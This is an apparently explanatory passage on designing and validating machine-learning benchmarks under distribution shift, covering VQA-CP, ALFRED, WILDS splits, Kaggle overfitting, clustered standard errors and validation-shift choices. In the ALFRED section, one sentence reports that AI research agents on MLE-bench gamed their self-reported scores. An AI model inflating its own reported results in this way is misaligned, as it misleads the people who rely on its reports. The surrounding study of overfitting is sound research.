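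The smaller weight may have brought some real improvement. It raised accuracy by two points on questions that were neither yes/no nor number questions, but lowered it by about two points on the same kind of question in the ID data. Teney, Kafle and colleagues take this as a sign of better generalisation, but it is hard to see in the overall score because yes/no and number questions dominate.

Researchers usually checked whether their methods still worked on ID data by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing it there, but this check could not reveal the damage. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally common. Inverting a 90:10 split gives 10:90, but inverting an even split changes nothing, so a method that avoids common answers does little harm when it trains on VQA v2. In the table, increasing the weight from 0 to 12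 lowers the score by 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP data but by only 2.7 points after retraining. The retrained model is also not the one whose test score the researchers reported.

A fresh test set with the same inverted frequencies would have confirmed all these gains. Researchers had to change the shift to show that the gains depended on it. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) did this with test sets aimed at different shortcuts. LMH, a debiasing method that had done well on VQA-CP, outperformed its underlying model on only a few of the other shifted sets.

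### New rooms, new ranking

Unlike VQA-CP, the ALFRED benchmark has a shifted validation set. An agent has to carry out instructions such as "Put a chilled pan on the counter" in simulated rooms. The validation and test sets each include some tasks in rooms from the training data and others in new rooms, and the new rooms differ between the two sets. The correct action sequences for the test tasks are private, and each account can submit predictions once a week.

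Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, developed an agent on the new validation rooms. The basic version completed 4.7% of tasks. A wider field of view brought this to 9.3%, matching each possible action with the view in its direction to 11.8%, and a component that separates moving around from handling objects to 13.8%. This put the agent ahead of comparable earlier systems, LWIT and ABP. The test scores reversed its lead over ABP (all figures are percentages of tasks completed):

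| Agent | New rooms, validation | New rooms, test | Training rooms, validation | Training rooms, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWIT | 9.7 | 8.4 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
| ABP | 12.6 | 15.4 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | 13.8 | 8.6 | 40.9 | 35.4 |

Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices suited the look of the validation rooms and not that of new rooms in general. That would be fitting the shift, but luck probably contributed. Success rates varied by about 3 points between random seeds, more than the agent's lead over ABP on the validation set and more than the gain from either of the last two components. Unfamiliar rooms also cannot explain why the agent did worse on the test tasks in training rooms, where it scored 5.5 points below its validation score while ABP scored 1.6 points above its own.

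Either way, the overfitting affected the validation score and not the test score. A separate validation set lets researchers make repeated choices without overfitting to the test set, which can then still measure the result. If Kim and colleagues had developed on the test rooms, their score would have been inflated, and they would have had no independent data to check it against. But the validation set was not good enough to guide development, and it did not lead them to a better agent.

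That protection ends when developers respond to a bad test result by changing the model and trying again. Kim and colleagues think reversals like theirs are common but rarely reach publication, because researchers keep modifying the model until it does well on the test. A published competitor could have been developed this way, in which case its test score would be too high as well. The figures in the table cannot show whether this happened with ABP.

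Automated research can overfit a validation set even more, because an AI agent can try hundreds of variants. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for such agents. The agents would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the candidates with the best test scores instead of the best validation scores. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores, and partly to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice. The gap is probably larger than the real loss, because choosing by test score also favours candidates that were lucky on the test.

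### Why heavily used ID tests have held up

Repeated use does not spoil every test set quickly, or the most popular benchmarks would have become worthless long ago. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 had been in use for almost a decade when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for them. Besides the fall in accuracy on ImageNet, they found a drop of 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10. Overfitting is a natural explanation for these drops. Mucsányi and colleagues, for instance, cite the study to support their remark that leading architectures are likely to overfit to benchmarks such as ImageNet.

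Recht and colleagues interpret their results differently. They divide the difference between a model's error on the old test set *S* and on the new one *S*′ into three parts:

*L*<sub>S</sub> − *L*<sub>S′</sub> = (*L*<sub>S</sub> − *L*<sub>D</sub>) + (*L*<sub>D</sub> − *L*<sub>D′</sub>) + (*L*<sub>D′</sub> − *L*<sub>S′</sub>).

*D* and *D*′ are the underlying distributions of the old and new test sets. The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, the second is the effect of the difference between the distributions, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is far too small to explain the fall in accuracy.

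One model's scores cannot separate adaptation from a difference in distribution, but the scores of many models can. Researchers had tuned the later models after years of results on the old test sets, so if adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost the most. They lost less. On CIFAR-10 the scores followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.69 points on the new one. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The slope on ImageNet was 1.11.

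Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three new versions of the ImageNet test set, which differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least often picked images, 3.2 points lower on the next, and 2.1 points higher on the version with the most often picked. A small decision about data collection can therefore produce a drop as large as the one they had found. They could not rule out that adaptation to the original test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, without changing the ranking.

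Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, and their private scores determine the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Public and private accuracy agreed closely even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. Even among the top submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effects were typically below one percentage point.

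Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had larger gaps between public and private scores. In one, the public and private parts were not random samples from the same distribution. Three others had very small test sets, with 90 public examples in one and 209 and 100 private examples in the other two. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more competitions where public and private scores diverge and examines two of them closely, Optiver and M5 Forecasting. In forecasting, the private data often come from a later period, so a gap may reflect a change over time rather than overfitting.

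Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, directly measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings, then compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller paraphrase dataset. The ranking of architectures stayed the same, except that two nearly equal ones changed places on each of two language tasks. However, one random search is a mild test of overfitting, because it does not use earlier results to choose the next setting and cannot reproduce the combined effect of many research groups working on the same test set for years.

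AI agents that do use earlier results have also overfitted less than one might expect. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, with a validation score after every round. Scores on data that the agents never saw rose along with the validation scores. The researchers then summarised each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly a line of text, and gave the summary to a new agent that had access to the training data but not the validation set. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

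The length of the summary matters because a short message can carry little information about individual validation examples. If there are only *M* possible messages, fixed in advance, and each leads to one model, then with probability 1 − δ every model's validation error is within

√(ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n*)

of its true error, where *n* is the number of validation examples. With a million possible messages and 5,000 examples, that is about 4 points at 95% confidence. Bertran and colleagues could also make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. The gains from doing so did not survive the summary.

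### Why this may not reassure designers of shifted tests

These studies compare random samples from one distribution or, in Recht's case, samples from two distributions that the researchers made as alike as they could. They are good evidence that developers rarely overfit the sample badly when the test set is large. They are much weaker evidence about whether developers overfit to the shift. Roelofs and colleagues exclude accuracy drops due to distribution shift from their study, and suggest that such shifts may be a more pressing problem than test set reuse.

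Tuning on the test set did little harm in the experiments by Fregonara and colleagues, partly because the same settings often worked best on the validation and test data. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, tuning on either set gave the same test accuracy, nearly always because it led to the same configuration. Under a shift, the best settings for the two sets can be far apart, as Nagarsekar and colleagues found on one of their protein tasks. A developer can then gain much more by tuning on the shifted test set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues argue for this reason that shifted splits increase the risk of adaptive overfitting.

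A short description also doesn't protect against fitting the shift. "For each question type, invert the training frequencies of the answers" would fit into 32 tokens. A new agent given this instruction and only the VQA-CP training data would reproduce the 83% on yes/no questions. Bertran and colleagues' bound would hold, because the score accurately estimates performance on data with inverted frequencies, but the score doesn't measure performance under any other shift.

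The 4,000 recordings in the Kaggle competition with seven people were not 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, because recordings from one person resemble each other. Shifted test sets often have this structure, with thousands of scans from a handful of hospitals. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test covers four hospitals. The average accuracy across the four estimates accuracy at hospitals in general with a standard error of at least 5/√4 = 2.5 points, however many scans each hospital contributes. If the errors in this average are independent across designs, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good designs will look about 6 points better than it is. Testing on more hospitals would reduce this error.

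## Which sets should a benchmark provide, and how should the data be divided?

Every evaluation set uses data that could have been used for training, so a designer should know what each set is for before deciding how large to make it. For example, testing on more hospitals makes a test score more reliable but leaves fewer hospitals for training.

### One training set and four evaluation sets

Csordás and colleagues recommend a validation set and a test set from the training distribution, plus a shifted validation set and a shifted test set. Koh and colleagues had already used this layout for several of the datasets in WILDS.

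| Set | What its score tells a developer | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | Whether training works, and which settings suit familiar data | Throughout development |
| OOD validation | Whether improvements carry over to shifted data | Throughout development |
| ID test | How well the finished model does on familiar data | Once, at the end |
| OOD test | How well the finished model does on shifted data that nobody used for tuning | Once, at the end |

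Koh and colleagues want developers to report results on an ID test set as well as an OOD one, because a new method can raise OOD accuracy in two ways. It may be better at the task, in which case ID accuracy rises too, or it may lose less accuracy under the shift. The ID validation score is a poor substitute for the ID test score, since developers have probably tuned their models on the validation set.

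The rules should also state whether developers may train on the validation data. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models that process graphs such as molecules and citation networks, compared ten methods. One of them used the OOD validation data to bring the training data closer to a shifted distribution. That method seldom did well on the test, but if it had, readers could not have told how much of its lead came from the extra data.

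### Assigning whole domains

If a designer shuffles photos from 300 cameras and then splits them, nearly every camera appears in every set, so no set is shifted. To test a model on new cameras, the designer has to divide the cameras among the sets first, then put each photo in its camera's set.

Koh and colleagues divided iWildCam by both camera and date. The dataset has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, each labelled with one of 182 classes (animal species, or "empty"). They picked cameras at random for the OOD validation and OOD test sets, then divided the remaining cameras' photos by date into training, ID validation and ID test sets. The two ID evaluation sets therefore contain photos that the training cameras took on other days. If a camera had photos from too few days to appear in all three sets, they put it in the training set. They also removed test photos of any species that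 never occurs in training, since no model could have learned to name it.

The other two datasets needed different methods:

| Set | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 photos, 243 cameras | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 76,863 images, before 2013 |
| ID validation | 7,314, same cameras | 33,560, same hospitals | 11,483, before 2013 |
| ID test | 8,154, same cameras | none | 11,327, before 2013 |
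| OOD validation | 14,961, 32 other cameras | 34,904, a fourth hospital | 19,915, 2013 to 2015 |
| OOD test | 42,791, 48 other cameras | 85,054, a fifth hospital | 22,108, from 2016 |

Camelyon17 covers only five hospitals, so Koh and colleagues deliberately chose the one whose tissue looked most distinctive as the test hospital. This makes the test hard, but the score is a poor guide to performance at a typical new hospital. Their standard model reached 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital.

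FMoW is divided by cut-off dates, and every set includes all five world regions. The cut-off dates meant discarding the later images from the original training data, which made the training set smaller.

If the shift is in the correlation between a cue and the label, the data shouldn't be divided by whole domains, because the same cues have to appear in every set. For real datasets, Gui and colleagues included each example in a set with a probability that depended on its combination of cue and label. Examples they didn't select remained available for the next set. This method leaves less data for training. In their HIV dataset, where the task is to predict whether a molecule inhibits the virus, splitting by correlation left 15,209 training examples, compared with 24,682 when splitting by type of molecule.

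### How related examples leak between sets

Even a careful division by domain can leave near-copies of the same example in two sets. If one copy is in the training set, the model can recognise the other instead of solving it. If the copies are in the OOD validation and OOD test sets, tuning on the validation set also tunes the model to the test set.

The usual cause is a shared source. Camera traps take photos in bursts, so Koh and colleagues kept each burst within one set. FMoW's original data include images of the same place from several years, so a model could label a building correctly in 2017 just by memorising it from 2010. The training, validation and test data therefore cover different places. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, all the comments on an article go in the same set.

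Camelyon17's ID validation set doesn't have this protection, because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches are 96 pixels wide and start 32 pixels apart, so they share two thirds of their area. The label depends only on a patch's central square, and these squares never overlap, but a validation patch can still look very much like a training patch.

This may help explain the scores in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), where a model got 96.8% on the training hospitals, 96.6% on ID validation, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. The drop from ID validation combines the effects of new hospitals and new slides. ID validation patches from new slides at the training hospitals would have separated the two effects. Koh and colleagues left out an ID test set because, in practice, nobody has labels for a random sample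 of patches from a slide but none for the rest of it.

Removing exact duplicates is necessary but not enough. Only 557 of the 637 Ampe clips that Biney and Aboah collected are distinct. They kept copies of the same clip in the same set, but both of their models still scored lower on pairs of players held out from training, with 0.418 for the video model and 0.811 for the joint model.

Text datasets can leak between sets through shared templates. If a program generates arithmetic problems by putting new names and numbers into "Ama has 7 apples and gives 3 to Kofi", shuffling them spreads versions of the same problem across every set, so the designer should assign whole templates to sets instead of individual sentences. MGSM, a set of school-level maths problems, contains each problem in several languages, and all the versions of a problem should likewise go into the same set.

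A workable rule for the OOD sets is to keep the largest group of similar examples together in one set, usually a whole domain. For the ID sets, the designer can keep together the largest such group within a domain, such as the examples from one patient, slide or day.

### What to compare the shifted score with

Koh and colleagues argue that subtracting the OOD test score from the ID test score, as most people will do, is the wrong way to measure the effect of the shift, because the two sets may differ in difficulty.

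Their example is GlobalWheat, where a model has to draw a box around every wheat head in a photo of a field. The training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America and Australia. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where the wheat grows more densely, so even a model trained on photos of those fields would be less accurate there.

If *A*(P→Q) is the accuracy of a model trained on distribution P and tested on Q, the raw gap has two parts:

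*A*(train→train) − *A*(train→test) = [*A*(train→train) − *A*(test→test)] + [*A*(test→test) − *A*(train→test)].

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty and the second is the effect of the shift. To measure the second, the designer needs a reference model that has learned from the test distribution. Koh and colleagues describe five reference settings, of which only the first two keep the test distribution fixed:

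| Setting | Reference model trains on | Reference score is for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test distribution | Test distribution | Needs a second training set, from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Both distributions | Test distribution | Uses up test data, and the model has to fit both distributions |
| Train-to-train | Training distribution | Training distribution | Includes any difference in difficulty |
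| Average | Training distribution | All groups together | Some groups may be harder than others |
| Random split | All data, shuffled | All data, shuffled | Includes any difference in difficulty |

They could not use test-to-test for any WILDS dataset, because the training set usually contains most of the data and no test set could supply a second one of that size. Mixed-to-test was the practical alternative. For GlobalWheat they moved half of the test images into the training set, took out as many European ones, and tested on the other half. The results for three datasets, in per cent, were:

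| Dataset | Train-to-train | Mixed-to-test | Under the shift | Raw gap | Gap with the test data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalWheat | 77.1 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3 | 48.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

Half of GlobalWheat's raw performance gap disappears when the comparison uses the same test images. In RxRx1, where a model uses microscope images to identify which gene treatment cells received, the raw gap instead understates the damage from the shift. This is because the test set has a larger share of a cell type that is easy for models to classify.

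The last column probably still underestimates the shift, since the reference model is trained on fewer examples of the test distribution than a test-to-test model would be. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues could spare only one of the test hospital's ten slides for training. Including it raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%.

The train-to-train setting needs no extra training, because the developer scores the same model on the ID test set. It is reasonable for iWildCam, whose designers assigned hundreds of cameras at random and so had no reason to expect the test cameras to be harder. The average setting is for subpopulation shift. On CivilComments, accuracy was 92.2% over all comments and 56.0% on the worst group, a gap of 36.2 points, but the labels for some groups may be less reliable. Koh and colleagues used a random split only for OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset of molecules,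 to match earlier work.

The benchmark's designer should run the mixed-to-test comparison and publish the result, because developers would have to train on test data to run it themselves. Developers who have only the standard sets tend to report raw gaps. For example, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) measures the drop on FMoW from ID validation accuracy to OOD test accuracy. For the standard model in WILDS, that drop in average accuracy would be 8.2 points, compared with 6.7 points when measured from the ID test set and 4.4 points from the mixed-to-test reference.

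### Count the domains before the examples

All of Camelyon17's 85,054 OOD test patches come from ten slides at one hospital, so they are far from independent. The same is true of the brain recordings in the Kaggle competition, which come from seven people.

Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to allow for this with clustered standard errors. The ordinary formula assumes that every example is independent. The clustered version adds a term for each pair of examples from the same group:

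SE² = SE²<sub>ordinary</sub> + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s̄*),

where *n* is the number of examples, *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub> are the scores on two different examples from one group, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If examples in a group succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. In terms of precision, nine questions were worth about as much as one independent question.

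Domains can differ much more than passages do. In the half of GlobalWheat's test set used above, accuracy ranged from 16.0% to 77.1% across 21 recording sessions, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. The standard error of the average is therefore 17/√21, or 3.7 points. This is probably too low, since several sessions took place at the same site.

Comparing two models on the same domains is easier, because a difficult field lowers both scores. The difference between the mixed-to-test model and the standard one had a standard deviation of only 8 points across the 21 sessions, so the standard error of the mean difference is about 1.8 points. A benchmark may therefore rank models correctly even if its scores don't accurately predict how well any of them would do in a new place. It should publish scores for each domain so that developers can calculate the standard error of the difference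 between models.

Random assignment doesn't make two sets equally difficult unless they contain many domains. The standard model's accuracy on iWildCam was 62.7% on the 32 validation cameras and 71.6% on the 48 test cameras, but its macro-F1 was higher on validation (37.4) than on test (31.0). Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the proportion of empty photos and the mix of species. If a designer knows in advance that such a factor affects difficulty, it makes sense to balance it across the sets.

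### Dividing twelve hospitals

Suppose 12 hospitals each contribute 2,000 scans, all from different patients. The designer keeps three hospitals for the OOD test set and two for OOD validation. They then split the scans from each of the other seven hospitals into 80% for training, 10% for ID validation and 10% for ID test.

To estimate the standard errors, assume that a model is right on 90% of scans from familiar hospitals and 80% of scans from new ones, and that its true accuracy varies between new hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. For *k* new hospitals with *m* scans each, the standard error in points is

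√(5²/*k* + 100² × 0.8 × 0.2/(*km*)).

| Set | Hospitals | Scans | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 7 | 11,200 | – |
| ID validation | the same 7 | 1,400 | 0.8 |
| ID test | the same 7 | 1,400 | 0.8 |
| OOD validation | 2 others | 4,000 | 3.6 |
| OOD test | 3 others | 6,000 | 2.9 |

The OOD test set has over four times as many scans as the ID test set, but its score has a much larger standard error because it estimates performance on hospitals in general from only three of them. The ID score estimates performance only on the seven known hospitals. If the designer ignored the grouping by hospital and treated the 6,000 scans as independent, the standard error would appear to be 0.5 points.

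Collecting four times as many scans from the same three hospitals would leave the error at 2.9. Using six hospitals with only 200 scans each would reduce it to 2.3, with a fifth of the original number of scans. For anyone still collecting data, money is therefore better spent on adding hospitals.

With the data already collected, each extra test hospital has to come out of training (OOD validation stays at two hospitals throughout):

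| Test hospitals | Training hospitals | Training scans | OOD test standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 14,400 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 12,800 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 11,200 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6 | 9,600 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 8,000 | 2.3 |

Holding back a hospital removes 1,600 scans from the training set and 400 from the two ID sets. The loss of variety may matter more than the loss of scans, because a model trained on five ways of staining or scanning is less likely to learn what they have in common than one trained on nine. Each extra test hospital also reduces the error by less. Going from one to two reduces it by 1.5 points, but going from four to five reduces it by less than 0.3. Two or three test hospitals seem a sensible compromise here, though the choice would change if hospitals varied more than assumed.

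The designer will usually have to estimate the standard deviation of 5 points from the test hospitals themselves. With only three hospitals, the conventional 95% interval of about two standard errors either way is far too narrow. The *t*-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimate, gives a multiplier of 4.3, so the interval would extend more than 12 points either way. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) similarly warns that intervals based on the normal approximation fail when language-model tests, including those with grouped questions, have small samples.

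When a benchmark has few domains, rotating them through the training, validation and test sets allows more of them to be used for testing. PovertyMap, a WILDS dataset for predicting wealth from satellite images, covers 23 African countries. Koh and colleagues divided them in five different ways, each with 13 or 14 countries for training and four or five each for OOD validation and the OOD test. Developers train a model for each division and average the scores. With the 12 hospitals, four rotations could test every hospital once, and the standard error from differences between hospitals would fall from 2.9 to about 1.4 points if errors at different hospitals are independent.

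Rotation requires developers to train several times, and it reuses each test hospital as training data in another rotation. Someone who studies the training data in every rotation will therefore have seen every test hospital, and can make design choices that suit the hospitals used for the final score. Rotation would be hard to justify for a benchmark that many groups will use for years, unless the designer also keeps a few hospitals out of the rotation.

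### How widely benchmarks use this layout

Gui and colleagues used the layout of a training set and four evaluation sets for all 34 shifted splits in *GOOD*, which cover 11 datasets. They separated the shifted data first, then shuffled the rest and divided it into training, ID validation and ID test sets. In the HIV dataset's split by type of molecule, the training set has 60% of the examples and each evaluation set has about 10%.

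Researchers still use the WILDS sets in 2026, though not always for their original purpose. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the iWildCam sets as intended, choosing checkpoints on the OOD validation set and reporting the score on the OOD test set. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* pools Camelyon17's two held-out hospitals into one target. Pooling them is legitimate because the paper chose its model on ID data, so neither hospital influenced the choice.

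A similar layout exists in OOD detection, where a model has to recognise inputs unlike its training data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the one used by OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks for this task. OpenOOD splits ImageNet's official validation images into 45,000 for the ID test set and 5,000 for ID validation. It uses 1,763 images from the OpenImage-O collection for OOD validation and puts the rest in the OOD test set, so validation and test use different images from the same source.

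These examples don't show how common the layout is across the field, and WILDS doesn't always follow it. RxRx1 has no ID validation set, and OGB-MolPCBA has neither ID set, partly because it has few molecules of each structural type.

Some datasets are too small to divide five ways. GOOD-WebKB, a dataset of university web pages, has 244 pages for training, 61 each for ID validation and the ID test, 125 for OOD validation and 126 for the OOD test. Eight of the nine methods that Gui and colleagues tested on new universities scored between 13.2% and 17.5%. With 126 test pages, the standard error of such a score is about 3 points, not counting differences between universities.

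## How different should the validation shift be from the test shift?

When a benchmark shifts both its validation and test sets, the two sets can share a shift, each can have its own, or the test set can have a more severe form of the validation shift.

| Design | Example | What the validation score tells a developer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift | Both sets have outputs of 21 to 40 tokens | What test score to expect | Developers fit the shift, and the test score hides it |
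| Related shift | Each set comes from a different new hospital | Whether a method copes with one unfamiliar source | The two shifts favour different models |
| Harder test | Validation has 21 to 30 tokens, the test 31 to 40 | Whether a method copes with a mild form of the shift | One set is far too easy or far too hard |

### Validation data with the test's own shift

When the validation and test sets are random samples of the same shifted data, their scores differ only because of sampling error and any overfitting to the validation set. This design predicts test performance at least as well as any other, but it also lets developers tune a model to the exact shift it will be tested on. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ with a validation set of this kind but advised developers not to tune on it.

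Keysers and colleagues wanted a test that changes how elements combine and very little else. A set of rules generates every CFQ question, and they call the individual rules atoms and the combinations compounds. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then be tested on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar atoms into a new compound.

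To measure how far two sets differ, they compare the share *p*<sub>k</sub> of each atom or compound *k* in the training set with its share *q*<sub>k</sub> in the test set:

divergence = 1 − Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub><sup>α</sup> *q*<sub>k</sub><sup>1−α</sup>.

"Measuring Compositional Generalization" sets α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The low value makes compound divergence depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds make up 90% and 10% of the test set. If their shares are reversed in training, the divergence is only 0.15, but if the more common test compound never occurs in training, it is 0.87.

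An algorithm then builds the split, starting with empty training and test sets and adding one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It occasionally removes examples to avoid getting stuck with a poor split. For the maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence at or below 0.02 and made compound divergence as high as they could, about 0.7. Splitting CFQ by output length gives a compound divergence of only 0.18. The three architectures they tested scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on average over three MCD splits.

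Keysers and colleagues tuned their models' hyperparameters on a random split and kept them for all the other splits. They recommend this for measuring how a model copes with an unknown test distribution. Tuning on validation data with the same divergence as the test set would instead show whether an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way that the developer knows in advance, because the hyperparameters would then carry information about the test set.

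Sometimes only the known shift matters, as when a hospital wants a model for its own new scanner. For a benchmark of generalisation, the reasoning behind the rule seems right, but following it leaves developers very little to tune by, because all three architectures scored above 95% on the random split even with a tenth of the training data. Csordás and colleagues object that the rule leaves it unclear what to use for developing new methods. The rule also can't be enforced once the labelled validation questions are public.

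### Validation data with a related shift

Designers can give the validation set a different shift from the test set, but of the same kind, as WILDS does by using separate cameras and hospitals for validation. Tuning on the validation hospital cannot fit a model to the peculiarities of the test hospital. Whether the tuning improves test performance depends on what the two shifts have in common, which designers of real datasets seldom know.

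In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) controlled how the validation shift related to the test shift. Their models predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They trained the models on patients from three regions of the United States, validated them on patients from hospitals with no recorded region, and tested them on patients from the South.

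The researchers added a copy of the correct answer to each patient's record as an extra feature, and flipped it with a probability that depended on the region. In the most extreme version, the flip rates in the three training regions were 0%, 10% and 20%, so a model could do very well by relying on the copy. The rate was 50% for validation and 90% in the test region.

The scores below are AUROCs for ordinary training on the pooled regions. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

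| Average flip rate in training | Model chosen on training regions | Model chosen on validation region |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 |

In the first row, choosing better among the trained models more than doubled the score, but the score was still well below the 0.87 or so that the same method reached without the extra feature. When the copy was already useless in training, the choice of validation data made no difference.

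A flip rate of 50% has an advantage because the copy then carries no information, so the best policy is to ignore it, as the researchers wanted a model to learn to do. In the test region, the best policy is to use the copy backwards. A model trained on that region's data did so and scored 0.963, but Zhang and colleagues note that it would transfer very poorly. Validation data with the test's flip rate could therefore have rewarded the wrong behaviour, as VQA-CP's test set did.

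Zhang and colleagues say the benefit was to be expected, since they had designed the validation region to lie between training and test. It did not appear on unmodified data. They compared the two ways of choosing a model for eight training methods on three tasks, one with the intensive-care records and two with chest X-rays. The validation domain led to the higher average score in only 5 of the 24 comparisons. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, and the South's intensive-care records were hardly shifted. Still, a separate hospital does not necessarily provide a useful intermediate shift.

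### A harder test on the same axis

Csordás and colleagues propose a harder test set, so that developers can measure progress on the validation set but a model that overfits it will do badly on the test. They consider this split easy to make in benchmarks of productivity.

Suppose a designer puts outputs of up to 20 tokens in the training set, 21 to 30 in validation and 31 to 40 in the test. Three invented models might score as follows, in per cent:

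| Model | Up to 20 tokens | 21 to 30 | 31 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes more than 20 tokens | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted until it could write 30 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| Gets each token right 99% of the time at any length | 90 | 77 | 70 |

A developer would choose the second model, and the test would reveal the mistake. If the validation set had also covered 31 to 40 tokens, the developer could have kept adjusting the model until it handled 40, and the test would not have revealed a problem. But the harder test only reveals a bad choice after the developer has made it. To catch it earlier, the developer could tune the model on 21 to 25 tokens and check it on 26 to 30.

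The third model loses seven points between validation and test only because longer outputs give it more chances to make an error. A designer should allow for some decline of this kind before attributing a drop to overfitting. The rules should also forbid training on the validation set, because that would shrink the gap between the longest training output and the shortest test output from 11 tokens to one.

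It is hard to know in advance where the useful lengths are. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, re-split SCAN at a series of length cutoffs, training on the shorter outputs and testing on the longer ones. Csordás and colleagues repeated this with their Transformers. These are median accuracies over five runs, so they can differ from the averages given earlier for a cutoff of 26:

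| Length cutoff | 22 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Universal with relative positions | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The relative Universal Transformer improves from 0.12 to a perfect score when the cutoff rises by two tokens. The two relative models tie near the bottom of the scale at a cutoff of 24 and at the top from 27 onward, so a developer could tell them apart only at 25 and 26. The standard model's scores do not rise steadily with the cutoff.

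Raising the cutoff adds training examples and removes test examples at the same time, so the table does not directly test graded validation and test sets. With a fixed training set, accuracy might fall more gradually as outputs get longer. A designer can check this by running several existing models before setting the lengths, and then choose ranges in which good and bad models get different scores.

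### Trials on algorithms and stories

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) tests whether neural networks can learn 30 classical algorithms for tasks such as sorting and finding shortest paths. It represents every problem as a graph. The training and validation graphs have 16 nodes and the test graphs have 64, so the validation set is in-distribution and models often score close to the maximum on it.

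Jung and Ahn (2023), in *Triplet Edge Attention for Algorithmic Reasoning*, replaced the validation graphs with 32-node ones, between the training and test graphs in size, to avoid overfitting to one graph size. An existing model's average test score rose from 74.1% to 77.7%, but scores for individual algorithms changed a lot in both directions. The score for Knuth-Morris-Pratt, a text-search method, rose from 19.5% to 62.9%, while the score for finding articulation points, the nodes whose removal would break a graph apart, fell from 88.3% to 54.4%.

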